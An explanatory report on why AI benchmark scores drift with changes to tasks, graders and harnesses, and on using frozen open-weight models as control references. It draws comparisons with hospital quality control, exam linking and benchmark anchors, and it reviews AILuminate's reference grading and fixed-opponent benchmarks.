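# Open-weight reference models as controls for frontier AI evaluations

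## Why can a score change when the model has not?

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and scores its output. Developers use the scores to decide whether a new model beats the old one, governments and independent testers use them to judge whether a model has reached some dangerous ability, and forecasters use them to plot trends. A score depends on the evaluation's software, machines and marking rules as well as on the model, and the people who maintain the evaluation keep changing those parts. Yet all these groups treat the score as a fact about the model. One proposed safeguard is to repeatedly run the evaluation on the same old open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If that model's score changed, the evaluator would suspect the evaluation.

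Suppose last year's best model scored 40% on a benchmark (a shared set of tasks and a method for scoring them) and a new model scores 46%. Between the two runs, the maintainers repaired some faulty tasks, replaced the program that marks the answers and updated the software that runs the tests. We can't tell from the two scores alone how much better the new model is. It could be six points better, no better at all if the repairs account for the whole gain, or ten points better if a bug in the update lowered its score by four.

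The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a real example of this. Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs benchmarks on many companies' models, and FrontierMath is its set of very hard mathematics problems. In November 2025, Epoch let models use ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each problem, and it re-ran a selection of strong models. It upgraded the test software in December and again in January 2026. The changelog lists only a new version number for each of these upgrades, with no re-runs. The day after the January upgrade, Epoch corrected one grader and one problem statement. It then re-graded old answers and re-ran the better models on the corrected problem. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports a larger revision in June 2026, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark.

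Such changes can affect scores more than the differences between models do. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found ambiguous task descriptions, tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" when the correct answer was listed as "96.124991…". With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive agent set-up, the same model scored 95%.

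### From task to score

A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. For an agent, meaning a model that works in many steps with tools, the task also includes an environment, which consists of files, installed programs, limits on time and memory, and sometimes internet access. Environments change over time. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, froze its environments as pre-built images, but nine of its 89 tasks still relied on something on the internet that later changed. Another eight tasks allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid solution to finish reliably.

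A model's score depends partly on the harness, the software that presents the tasks, runs the model with its tools and collects the results. The harness includes a scaffold, which turns the model into an agent: the prompts, the tools and the loop that decides what happens next. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems, under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Simpler settings, such as the maximum answer length, also matter. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, varied only this limit while running Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on school mathematics problems. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. A limit of 256 looks reasonable, but it cut off 59.2% of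 the answers.

The inference stack sits between the harness and the weights (the trained parameters). It consists of the software, settings and hardware that turn weights into outputs. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues (2026) in which one reasoning model's score on the same kind of mathematics problems varied by 16.6 points across five inference engines, with the weights, prompts and hardware held fixed. Many evaluators rent this stack from a hosting company instead of running it themselves. When Epoch AI sent the same questions to several hosts of the same open-weight models, some hosts returned empty or truncated replies. One host never received the reasoning-effort setting, so the low, medium and high settings all performed alike.

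An evaluation run produces an output, which may be a short answer or, for an agent, a transcript of every step together with the final state of the environment. An evaluator can save these outputs and grade them again without rerunning the model.

The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an output is correct or acceptable. Even in a simple program, the choice of rules can change the score. Verma scored the same set of Qwen3-8B answers with three different rules for finding the final number in each. Taking the last number in the text gave 90.37%. Taking the number after a required marker gave 87.87%, because some answers put the final value elsewhere. A looser rule that searched for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

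NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, separates generating outputs from evaluating them in this pipeline. It says evaluators should always evaluate outputs the same way across models, but it allows more freedom in how they generate them, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. This separation also helps with finding faults, since regrading stored outputs can reveal a change in the grader, while detecting a change anywhere earlier requires running a model again.

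### An equation for the score

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, puts the dependence into one line, slightly shortened here:

$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta_{m,t};\, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

Y is the observed score. Seven letters stand for the conditions: the model m, the benchmark family b and its version v, the prompting or agent protocol p, the resource budget r (how much computation the model may use to answer), the judge or scoring procedure j, and the date t. θ (theta) is the model's underlying ability, which nobody observes directly and which may have several dimensions. The function h converts θ into an expected score for a given benchmark, version, protocol, budget and judge. The error term ε covers everything else, such as chance variation between runs. In the full version, Y and ε also carry all seven letters as labels.

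Costa calls this "an accounting identity" and does not fit it to data. It is useful for showing what a comparison cannot determine. In the example of the 40% and 46% models, m changed, but so did v and j, and perhaps p, so the difference in Y alone cannot show how much each change contributed.

The notation labels ability with a date as well as a model name because a company can change the model behind its interface without changing the name. A reference model doesn't need the date if its weights are downloaded and its inference stack is fixed. The notation has no symbol for the test software or the inference stack itself. The letters p and r cover only the settings that an evaluator chooses, so a bug introduced by a software update changes h without changing any label in the record.

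### Three kinds of change in the evaluation

A model's score can change because the tasks become easier or harder to pass. For example, if ten of a benchmark's 100 programming tasks need a library that disappears from the internet, a model can lose up to ten points without anyone deciding to change the benchmark. When the maintainers restore a copy of the library, every competent model gains up to ten points. Repairs usually raise scores. In the Terminal-Bench revision, which fixed 28 tasks, the largest gain for an unchanged pairing of agent and model was 12.1%.

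Grader drift is a change over time in how a grader scores the same output. For example, a grading model might accept chemistry answers without units in March, then reject them in September after its developer updates it over the summer. The score for the same stored answers would then fall, say from 71% to 66%. *QuantiBias* (2026) documents a real case in which a Gemini model used as a grader changed its labels on 150 answers within a day, although the researchers had altered nothing. When a Claude model graded the same answers twice, 95.3% of its main decisions matched. Drift can also affect some scores more than others. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), moving from one version of a grading model to the next replaced 59% of the research proposals ranked in the top 30%, although the proposals had not changed.

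A harness regression is an unintended change in scores caused by a change in the harness or the machines it runs on. For instance, an update might shorten the time limit on each command from ten minutes to one, cutting off long compilations and lowering the score by three points. A regression can also inflate scores. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examined an agent benchmark that determines the correct final state by replaying a reference solution in the agent's own environment, without undoing the replay afterward. If the harness scores the attempt after the session has ended, it grades the state left by the reference solution instead of the agent's. A change in timing can therefore affect which state is graded, even if the grading rule stays the same.

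Epoch's tenfold increase in the token budget was deliberate rather than a regression, but it could still change scores. Careful record-keeping helps a lot with deliberate changes. Terminal-Bench now numbers its releases by what users have to redo. If tasks, environments or resources change, users have to run the models again, and if the grader changes, they have to regrade the stored outputs. If only documentation or something similar changes, the old results remain valid. The scheme depends on the maintainers knowing what has changed, so it cannot account for the vanished library or the silently updated grader until somebody notices them.

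### The proposal and its assumptions

The most direct check on the six-point gain would be to run last year's model again, and evaluators sometimes do. But they can run a closed model only while its developer serves it, and NAAIMES warns that a provider's configuration changes can degrade a model in ways that are hard to see in overall results. The proposal is therefore to store the weights of one or more open models and run them through the whole evaluation on a regular schedule, and whenever a task, a grader or the harness changes. A model kept for this purpose is called a reference model, and several of different ability and origin form a reference panel. The new model being evaluated is the target model. Because the reference model has not changed, the evaluator attributes any change in its score to the evaluation, much as a laboratory checks its equipment by re-measuring a control sample.

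In the terms of the equation, with all the conditions of each run folded into h, the reference's change in score is

$$Y_{\text{now}} - Y_{\text{then}} = \left[h_{\text{now}}(\theta) - h_{\text{then}}(\theta)\right] + (\varepsilon_{\text{now}} - \varepsilon_{\text{then}})$$

The ability θ is the same on both dates, so only the evaluation and the noise can explain the difference. If a reference scored 30% last year and scores 34% now, the simplest correction subtracts four points from the new model's six, leaving two. This assumes that the evaluation shifted equally for models at 30% and 40%. Costa's comparison of two versions of one benchmark gives some reason to doubt that assumption. We also can't tell from the four-point shift alone whether the tasks, the grader or the harness produced it.

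Using open-weight models as a fixed reference is so far mostly a proposal. Costa proposes "a repeated open-weight sentinel panel" as one of nine design requirements for measuring AI progress. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) gives software teams similar advice, but holds the tasks fixed instead of the models. Jarmak recommends replaying a small set of tasks whenever the system under test changes, and treating a task as a new version if its request, starting state, tools or verifier changes, because comparing scores from before and after such an edit can show an improvement that never happened. There is some direct evidence for using a frozen reference when people do the grading. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), frozen models seemed to get worse as raters' standards rose, and comparisons among other frozen models removed most of the apparent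 decline.

The inference works only if the reference model stays the same, faults in the evaluation affect it as they affect the target, and its scores are steady enough for a real shift to be detectable.

The 16.6-point spread across inference engines came from a single set of weights, so moving the reference model to a new engine may change how it behaves even though its stored weights stay the same. But an evaluator who keeps the reference on the old engine permanently will miss any fault that the new engine introduces when running the target model.

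It is more doubtful that the reference and target react alike. Verma tested a faulty method of scoring multiple-choice questions, which looked for the answer letter at the very start of the model's reply although the prompt format did not reliably put it there. Compared with letting the model write out its answer, this method lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 56 points, Llama-3.1-8B's by 12.6 and Mistral-7B's by 1.6. An evaluator using Mistral as the only reference would have seen a drop small enough to ignore, while a target like Qwen lost most of its score. Some faults even give some models an advantage over others. Anthropic recounts that METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found tasks that asked agents to reach a stated threshold while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction therefore scored lower than models that ignored it.

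*Benchmarks as Software* found that the Terminal-Bench repairs raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points and left their order almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.958. A stable ranking is not enough to justify subtracting a reference model's shift from a target model's gain. That requires the repairs to have moved both scores by about the same amount, and agents can keep their order while their scores move by very different amounts.

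A score can change because of noise alone. Epoch AI ran the open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, under different prompts and sampling settings. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of the same implementation varied about as much. This six-point spread is as large as the gain in the opening example. An evaluator who saw a reference model's score move that far between two single runs could not yet conclude that anything had changed.

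## How do laboratories and exam boards detect a drifting instrument?

Hospital laboratories have to separate real changes in their patients from noise and equipment faults. A laboratory might measure creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, in several hundred people a day. Over a year, it replaces the chemicals, recalibrates the analyser and changes staff. The patients change too, so a high average on Tuesday could mean sicker patients or a faulty analyser. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (JCGM, 2012) defines instrumental drift as a change in readings over time that comes from the instrument itself, and not from the quantity being measured or any recognised outside influence. To detect drift, laboratories regularly measure something that should not change.

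### The control chart

The laboratory begins with a large stock of stable control material, often processed serum (the liquid part of blood), in small vials. While the analyser is working well, staff measure this material repeatedly over several weeks and calculate the mean and standard deviation of the readings. They then measure a vial with every batch of patients' samples and plot the reading on a Levey-Jennings chart, which has time along the bottom and horizontal lines at the mean and at one, two and three standard deviations on either side. Staff check the chart before releasing the patients' results.

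The standard deviation has to include variation between days. NIST's *Measurement Process Characterization*, part of a statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that readings taken minutes apart capture only the instrument's short-term precision, and that day-to-day variation is often larger. A laboratory that set its limits from one afternoon's repeats would make them too narrow and get constant false alarms. NIST asks for at least 100 past readings before a laboratory fixes the baseline. It also says staff should measure the control exactly as they measure everything else, so a laboratory that reports the average of two readings should average two readings of the control.

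Suppose the control has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 2, and nine batches give these readings:

| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 99.1 | 101.4 | 100.3 | 97.8 | 100.9 | 102.3 | 103.1 | 102.6 | 104.4 |
| Standard deviations from the mean | −0.45 | +0.70 | +0.15 | −1.10 | +0.45 | +1.15 | +1.55 | +1.30 | +2.20 |

No reading comes near the three-standard-deviation limit of 106, and only the ninth passes 104. But the last four are all above 102, one standard deviation over the mean. If the analyser were steady, a given set of four consecutive readings would all be more than one standard deviation from the mean, on the same side, only about once in 800 times. The laboratory therefore withholds the results of batch nine and looks for a fault.

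The readings broke one of a set of rules that the clinical chemist James Westgard and colleagues published in 1981. In *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules*, Westgard treats a single reading more than two standard deviations from the mean as a warning, which prompts staff to check the chart for the patterns below. Any one of these patterns is enough to reject the batch.

| Pattern in the control readings | Usual kind of error |
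|---|---|
| One reading beyond three standard deviations | Random |
| One reading above +2 and another below −2 in the same batch | Random |
| Two in a row beyond the same two-standard-deviation line | Systematic |
| Four in a row beyond the same one-standard-deviation line | Systematic |
| Ten in a row on the same side of the mean | Systematic |

Laboratories combine rules because any single limit is either too strict or too loose. A laboratory that rejected batches at a limit of two standard deviations would lose 9% of its good batches with two control readings per batch, and almost 18% with four. A limit of three standard deviations reduces false rejections to about 1%, but misses errors large enough to matter medically.

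Most laboratories use at least two controls, one with a normal level of the substance and one with a high level. *QC – The Multirule Interpretation* works through 20 batches of a cholesterol test with controls at 200 and 250 milligrams per decilitre. In batch 3 both controls read too high, which points to an error across the whole range. By batch 10 the high control has read too low twice in a row while the lower one is normal. Westgard reads this as the analyser starting to fail at high concentrations, which the laboratory would have missed with only the lower control. A fault in an AI evaluation may also affect only the strong models or only the weak ones, which is a good reason to use a panel of reference models instead of just one.

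Small permanent shifts are harder to detect. NIST recommends a running average that gives recent readings more weight:

$$z_t = \lambda y_t + (1 - \lambda)\, z_{t-1}$$

Here y is the latest reading, z is the running average and λ (lambda) is a weight, usually 0.2 to 0.3. Averaging cancels some of the noise, so the limits can be closer to the mean. With λ at 0.2, the three-standard-deviation limits for z in our example are 98 and 102 instead of 94 and 106. Suppose the analyser starts to read three units too high. If every reading were exactly 103, the running average would pass 102 at the fifth reading. A laboratory that waited for a single reading above 106 would need 15 readings on average.

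NIST illustrates this with years of measurements of a one-kilogram weight. The process shifted slightly after 1985. Only a few points crossed the limits on the ordinary chart, and the shift was visible only to someone who looked at the whole plot. The running average crossed its limits repeatedly from 1986 on.

After an alarm, NIST advises repeating the measurement first, in case the reading was due to chance or a mistake. If the fault is real, the laboratory repairs the instrument and measures the test items again. Westgard adds that staff have to start a new series of control readings after a repair, because the earlier ones no longer reflect how the instrument behaves.

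### Check standards and certified materials

A control vial is a check standard, an object that a laboratory measures regularly to verify that its instruments still give the same readings. NIST suggests thinking of a check standard as a database of measurements, because the object is of little use without its past readings. The object also has to be stable, always available and similar to what the laboratory normally measures.

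A check standard shows only that something has changed. If the analyser has read two units too high since it was installed, the control's mean will include those two units and every later reading will look normal. NIST likewise notes that if a process is badly specified or calibrated, control procedures can guarantee only that its measurements are comparable with each other. The check standard itself may also have changed. For the kilogram shift, NIST tentatively suggests that a reference weight may have been damaged or changed in value.

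A laboratory needs a certified reference material to find out whether its readings are correct. *Calibration lab definitions* (2022), from the accreditation body IAS, repeats the Vocabulary's definition of such a material as one for which an authoritative body has used valid procedures to document one or more property values, with their uncertainties and traceability. NIST explains traceability as an unbroken chain of calibrations back to a specified standard, typically a national or international one. If the certificate gives 98.0 ± 0.4 and the analyser reads 100, the laboratory knows that the analyser reads about two units too high, even on the first day. NIST sells more than 1,300 such materials (Gutierrez, 2026). When a batch sells out, NIST certifies a new one with its own values, so the chain does not depend on any one batch.

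An open-weight model can serve at most as a check standard. No authority can certify that a model truly solves 34% of a benchmark, because the only way to find that figure is to run the benchmark, faults included. A certifying body usually obtains a value by a better method than the ones the value will be used to check, and AI evaluation has no such method. Even a certified value isn't a known true value, and JCGM notes that many metrologists regard true values as unknowable. Without a better method, a reference model could have scored the same on FrontierMath every month even though 42% of the problems needed correction or removal.

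### When the control does not behave like the samples

The method assumes that when the instrument changes, the control's reading changes in the same way as patients' readings. Chemists call this property commutability. IUPAC's *commutability of a reference material* (2021), from the international body that standardises chemical terms, defines it by comparing results from two measurement procedures. A reference material is commutable if the relation between its two results closely fits the relation found for ordinary samples. For example, if a new procedure raises both patients' results and the control's by 10%, the control is commutable for that change. If the control's result did not change, it would not alert the laboratory to the shift in patients' results.

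*Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in a Nanjing hospital where quality controls failed to detect a large shift. On 16 November 2017, staff noticed creatinine results that did not fit the patients' symptoms or earlier tests. Someone had accidentally started a new lot of reagent (the chemicals that react with the sample) without the usual comparison. Results for the two controls had moved by 0.3% and 1.0%, well within the Westgard rules. When the laboratory measured 20 patients' samples with both lots, the new lot gave results 34% higher on average. The staff caught the error before any reports went out and retested all 360 affected patients with the old reagent.

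The individual results show that matching the control's level to the patients' would not have been enough:

| Sample | Old reagent (µmol/L) | New reagent (µmol/L) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower control | 135.0 | 134.6 | −0.3% |
| Patient 10 | 132.1 | 237.3 | +79.6% |
| Patient 11 | 134.3 | 142.0 | +5.7% |

All three samples had almost the same creatinine level under the old reagent. Chen and colleagues suggest that the controls were insensitive because they have a different matrix (everything in the sample apart from the substance being measured). The two patients also differ a lot from each other, so no single correction would have fixed everyone's results. Verma's tests of answer extraction suggest that an open-weight model may likewise react differently to a fault than a target model with the same score.

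This was an extreme case of a common problem. Miller, Erek and colleagues (2011), in *Commutability limitations influence quality control results with different reagent lots*, collected 1,483 cases in which a laboratory had measured both a control and patients' samples before and after a change of reagent lot. The control changed by a significantly different amount from the patients' samples in 40.9% of cases. Even when the control had moved by less than one standard deviation, its change differed significantly from that of the patients' samples in 37.7% of cases. Many of these differences may have been too small to affect anyone's treatment, since statistical significance doesn't measure medical importance. Still, Miller and colleagues concluded that controls could not verify whether patients' results were consistent across lots.

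Control results can also shift when patients' results have not. *A modified quality control protocol for infectious disease serology* examined 88 control results after changes of reagent lot. A quarter of them lay more than three standard deviations from the old mean, and one lay 7.71 standard deviations away, which caused the laboratory to reject batches it should have accepted. The same effect can make laboratories look less consistent with each other than they are. *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future* describes a Dutch quality programme that sent laboratories two sets of controls for six enzymes. Results from different laboratories varied by 4.6 to 10.8% on the ordinary controls, but only by 2.2 to 4.9% on the commutable ones.

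Laboratories deal with this by testing new reagents on real samples. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* advises measuring at least three patients' samples with a new lot before using it, and advises against validating a new lot with a control alone. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to run recent target models, as well as the reference, through both the old and new versions of an evaluation.

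Laboratories can also monitor the patients' results themselves. In Nanjing the daily median had stayed between 61 and 70 µmol/L for a month, then jumped to 102 with the new reagent. This works because the average patient at a large hospital hardly changes from one day to the next. It would be much less useful for AI evaluations, because evaluators test only a few new models a month and expect them to be better than the last ones.

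A laboratory can miss drift even when its controls signal it. *Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay* (Koerbin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an Australian laboratory that measured gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage hearing at high doses. In May 2016 the manufacturer recalled the test because it read 15–20% too high. The laboratory's controls had given ten signals before the recall, but staff treated the rule that triggered them as only a warning, and repeat tests came out normal. A moving average of patients' results would have revealed the shift two months before the recall.

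The laboratory switched to another company's test, then returned in October to a revised version of the original, which now read 20% too low. A second recall revealed this only in March 2017. Koerbin and colleagues blame the practice of adjusting a control's target after a change of method. The laboratory did this because controls often shift for harmless reasons, but resetting the target also removes the evidence of a real error. Several readings still fell below the lower limit, but staff put off acting on them because they had taken the limits from the other company's test and thought them too narrow. An AI evaluator who records a new expected score for the reference model after every software update would make the same mistake.

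Before a lot of control material runs out or expires, the laboratory measures the new lot alongside it for a while. If the old lot still gives normal results, the analyser is probably steady, and the laboratory can trust the mean it calculates for the new lot. If the old lot runs out before this comparison, the laboratory cannot tell whether an unexpected mean comes from the new material or from the analyser.

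### Shared questions and shared candidates

Exam boards have the same problem. They want a mark of 60 to mean the same this year as it did last year, but they cannot reuse last year's paper because candidates would have seen the questions.

One solution is to keep some questions secret and include them in both papers. Suppose the average score is 60% in both years, but the average on the shared questions rises from 55% to 60%. This year's candidates are evidently stronger, so the rest of the paper must have been harder, and the board raises their marks to compensate. The other solution is to have the same group of people take both papers. Apart from the effects of practice and tiredness, any difference in their average scores then comes from the papers. Both solutions are forms of linking, and a later question covers the formulas. A reference model can serve as a shared candidate, with the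 advantage over a person that it keeps no memory of the first sitting.

The difficulty of a shared question can change over time. Some questions leak, teachers start preparing students for others, and a question about postage rates may become harder as fewer young people send letters. Boards therefore compare each shared question with the rest and stop using it to link papers if its difficulty has changed relative to the others. They also replace shared questions a few at a time so that each paper overlaps with the one before, but small errors in each link add up over a long series of papers.

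### Re-scoring old answers

Scores on essays and written explanations can also drift, because human raters may become stricter or more generous over the years. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils and reports trends over decades. While its raters score the current answers, its computer system sends 5% of answers in large state samples and 25% in smaller national ones to a second rater. This shows whether this year's raters agree with each other, but not whether they have all become stricter.

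NAEP therefore also uses trend scoring. The system gives current raters a pool of answers that other raters scored in an earlier assessment, and staff compare the two sets of scores. Since the answers are identical, any consistent difference must come from the scoring. NAEP requires this for reporting science trends, and in 2000 its raters re-scored answers that pupils had written in 1996. In 2020, raters re-scored answers from the 2012 reading test for nine-year-olds, as NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* records. (NCES is the National Center for Education Statistics, which runs NAEP.)

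The required level of agreement depends on the test item. NCES expects nearly 100% exact agreement on a simple two-point mathematics question, but accepts 60% on a complex writing task with a six-point scale. In trend scoring, agreement with the old scores should be about as high as the earlier raters' agreement with each other. If two raters in 2012 gave the same score 85% of the time, 84% agreement between the 2012 and 2020 raters is no cause for concern, but 70% suggests that the standard has changed.

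The rate of agreement alone can hide a drift, however, so the difference in averages matters more for a trend. Suppose new raters give 85 of 100 old answers the same score as before. If they score eight of the others a point higher and seven a point lower, the average rises by only 0.01 points. If they score all 15 a point lower, the average falls by 0.15 points, although the rate of agreement is the same.

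Raters can score stored answers any number of times, but the answers are useful only while the question and its marking guide remain in use. NCES says staff rarely change a guide after its first full use. When NAEP retires a question, it can no longer use the old answers to check current scoring, so every new assessment has to keep some old questions.

Trend scoring cannot detect scoring errors that affect only a new kind of answer. NCES's *Results from Additional Quality Control Procedures to Capture Missing Student Responses* describes an example from multiple-choice questions in 2025. Staff noticed unusually many missing answers and found that some pupils had ticked, crossed or circled the ovals on the answer sheet instead of filling them in, which the scoring machine had counted as missing answers. Running correctly filled-in sheets from an earlier year through the machine would not have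 revealed the problem. AI graders could similarly mis-score a new model's answers if they are written in an unfamiliar format.

### Fixed references in computing

Processor benchmarks have used a fixed reference machine for decades. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body, publishes sets of programs that measure computer speed. A computer's score on each program is the time a reference machine took divided by the time the computer takes. If the reference machine took 1,000 seconds and a new computer takes 200, the new computer scores 5. The reference machine for SPEC's 2017 set was a Sun Fire V490, a server with a processor from 2006.

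SPEC's reference machine works more like a unit of measurement than a control sample. SPEC measured the reference times once and published them, and testers do not rerun the old server when they test a new computer. The choice of reference machine does not affect comparisons between computers. If the reference takes R seconds and computers A and B take a and b seconds, their scores are R/a and R/b, and the ratio between them is b/a, whatever R is. The same is true of the overall scores, because SPEC combines the ratios with a geometric mean. But the stored times would not reveal a fault in the test software that slowed every computer tested after a certain date.

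When a set of benchmark programs becomes obsolete, SPEC retires it and publishes a new set with new reference times. It offers no formula for converting old scores into new ones, so anyone who wants a long trend has to find computers tested on both sets and use their results to link the scores, as an exam board would use candidates who sat both exams.

The Computer Go Server is closer to the proposal for AI. Programs connect to it to play the board game Go against each other, and the server rates them on the Elo scale. Elo predicts results only from the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would change no prediction, and the whole list could drift up or down as programs come and go. To prevent this, the server fixes the ratings of a few anchor programs, including a particular version of the free program GNU Go, which is set at 1,800. Unlike SPEC's old server,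 the anchor is still in use, playing against the other programs.

Its weakness is that Go programs have improved enormously since. On the Elo scale, a player who is D points weaker than an opponent can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

points per game. Against a program rated 3,000, GNU Go would win about one game in 1,000. A few hundred games between them would therefore say almost nothing about whether the stronger program deserves 3,000 or 3,300. The server has to rely on programs in between, each of which plays opponents a little above and a little below itself. This resembles the metrologists' chain of calibrations, but every link adds some uncertainty, and the best programs are the furthest from the anchor.

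## Which AI evaluations already use fixed reference models?

Many evaluations compare new models with a fixed older one, but hardly any use the older model to check the evaluation itself. MLCommons, a non-profit that runs industry benchmarks, grades chatbots by comparing them with small open-weight models. Several well-known benchmarks score a model by how often it beats a fixed opponent. Both practices are well documented. It is less common for several government institutes to test the same open-weight model and compare their results, and the clearest example is a small pilot from 2024. It is rarer still to re-run a fixed model regularly to detect drift in the evaluation, as hospital laboratories do with control samples. Neither MLCommons nor the government institutes describe doing this on a schedule.

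### A yardstick for safety grades

AILuminate is MLCommons' benchmark of chatbot safety. The official test sends a chatbot 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards such as violent crime, self-harm and defamation. A grader made up of several language models decides whether each answer violates a written standard, and people check a small share of its decisions. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain how MLCommons turns these decisions into a grade. A system's score S is its percentage of violating answers, and most grades depend on the ratio of that score to the score of a reference system:

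$$S^* = \frac{S_{\text{system}}}{S_{\text{reference}}}$$

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violating answers, whatever the reference's score |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or below |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 up to 3 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

MLCommons sets the reference score using the tested systems that have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. It takes the two with the fewest violations and uses the worse of their two scores, both overall and for each hazard. If those two violate the standard in 6% and 10% of answers, the reference score is 10%. This guarantees that at least two small open models earn a grade of Good or better.

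MLCommons does not name the pair, but the better model was probably Google's Gemma 2 9B, and a model graded Good probably set the reference score. Only the better model of the pair can have fewer violations than the reference, and Gemma is the only small open model graded Very Good among the 15 systems from 2024 listed in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*.

MLCommons has not published a schedule for updating the reference. Its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* ties every official score to a release version and says each release will note changes to the prompts, but gives no rule for when new reference models replace the old ones. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and so raise the standard for everyone. Suppose a better pair of small models lowers the reference score from 10% to 5%. An unchanged chatbot with 4% violating answers would go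 from a ratio of 0.4 to 0.8, and its grade would drop from Very Good to Good. Updating the reference makes sense if the grade is meant to compare a chatbot with its current rivals. To track one chatbot over several years, however, an evaluator would have to keep the reference fixed.

Dividing by the reference score protects the grades from some changes in the grader. Suppose again that a chatbot scores 4% and the reference 10%. If a stricter grader doubles both scores, to 8% and 20%, the ratio is still 0.4 and the chatbot keeps its grade of Very Good. If it instead adds five points to both, the scores become 9% and 15%, the ratio rises to 0.6, and the grade falls to Good.

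A simple model of the grader shows which errors cancel. Let s be the true share of violating answers, c the share of those that the grader catches, and f the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{observed share} = cs + f(1-s) = f + (c-f)\,s$$

If f is zero, the observed shares are c times the true ones, and c cancels in the ratio. A positive f adds almost the same amount to both shares, which pulls the ratio towards 1. With c at 100% and f at 5%, true scores of 4% and 10% become 8.8% and 14.5%, so the ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.61. The same error makes a bad chatbot look better. If its true score is 35%, its ratio falls from 3.5 to 2.6, and its rating changes from Poor to Fair. This assumes that c and f are the same for both systems. If the grader misreads one model's style of answer more often than the other's, c will not cancel.

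MLCommons tuned its grader to miss as few violations as possible, and accepted many false alarms as a result. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the reference's score has the same bias, "substantially mitigating" the effect on grades. But taking the ratio of the two scores cancels false alarms less well than other errors, so it only partly protects the grades. Ghosh and colleagues also acknowledge that the uncertainty in a result can span several grades. The top grade has no such protection because it doesn't depend on the reference. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.2% of acceptable answers, even a perfectly safe chatbot would usually exceed the top grade's 0.1% limit.

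The ratio also hides any drift it cancels. To use the reference as a control, MLCommons would have to keep the same pair of models across releases, record each model's violation rate every time and investigate any jump. MLCommons' *Technical Users* recommends AILuminate for tracking "alignment drift", but the term there refers to chatbots becoming less safe after further training.

Some comparisons use a common reference model without running any tests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, compares other models with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on its model pages. It takes Nemotron's scores from Nvidia's documentation and leaves out benchmarks where the versions differ. Using a common model makes the pages easier to read, but it cannot reveal differences between Nvidia's test set-up and another developer's.

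### Fixed opponents

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto are automatic benchmarks for open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer. A grading model compares a new model's answer to each request with a fixed opponent's and picks the better one. The new model's score is roughly the share of comparisons it wins. Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto* describes the original version, which used 500 requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. GPT-4-Turbo was the grader, and the default opponent was GPT-4-0314, a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* has results for 72 models against this opponent. o1-mini scored highest, at 0.79 out of 1.

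Later versions replaced those opponents. AlpacaEval 2.0 changed both its opponent, to a preview version of GPT-4, and its grader, according to a copy of its documentation at Ecosyste.ms. A model's win rate could therefore change between versions for either reason. The second version of Arena-Hard apparently uses OpenAI's o3-mini as its opponent. A model scores 50 against itself, and Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2* lists o3-mini at exactly 50, with DeepSeek R1 at 57.4 and Qwen3-32B at 44. Other tools let the user choose the opponent. In EvalScope's *Arena Mode*, for instance, the user names a baseline model and the software matches every candidate against it.

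A fixed opponent is a poor way to detect drift in the grader because its score is always 50%. If the grader became biased towards long answers, new models' win rates would change but the opponent's score would not. AlpacaEval's developers found that models could raise their win rates by writing longer answers, so they added a correction for length. This raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. The correction also changed the scores of models that had not themselves changed, but the developers kept publishing the raw win rates, so readers can see its effect.

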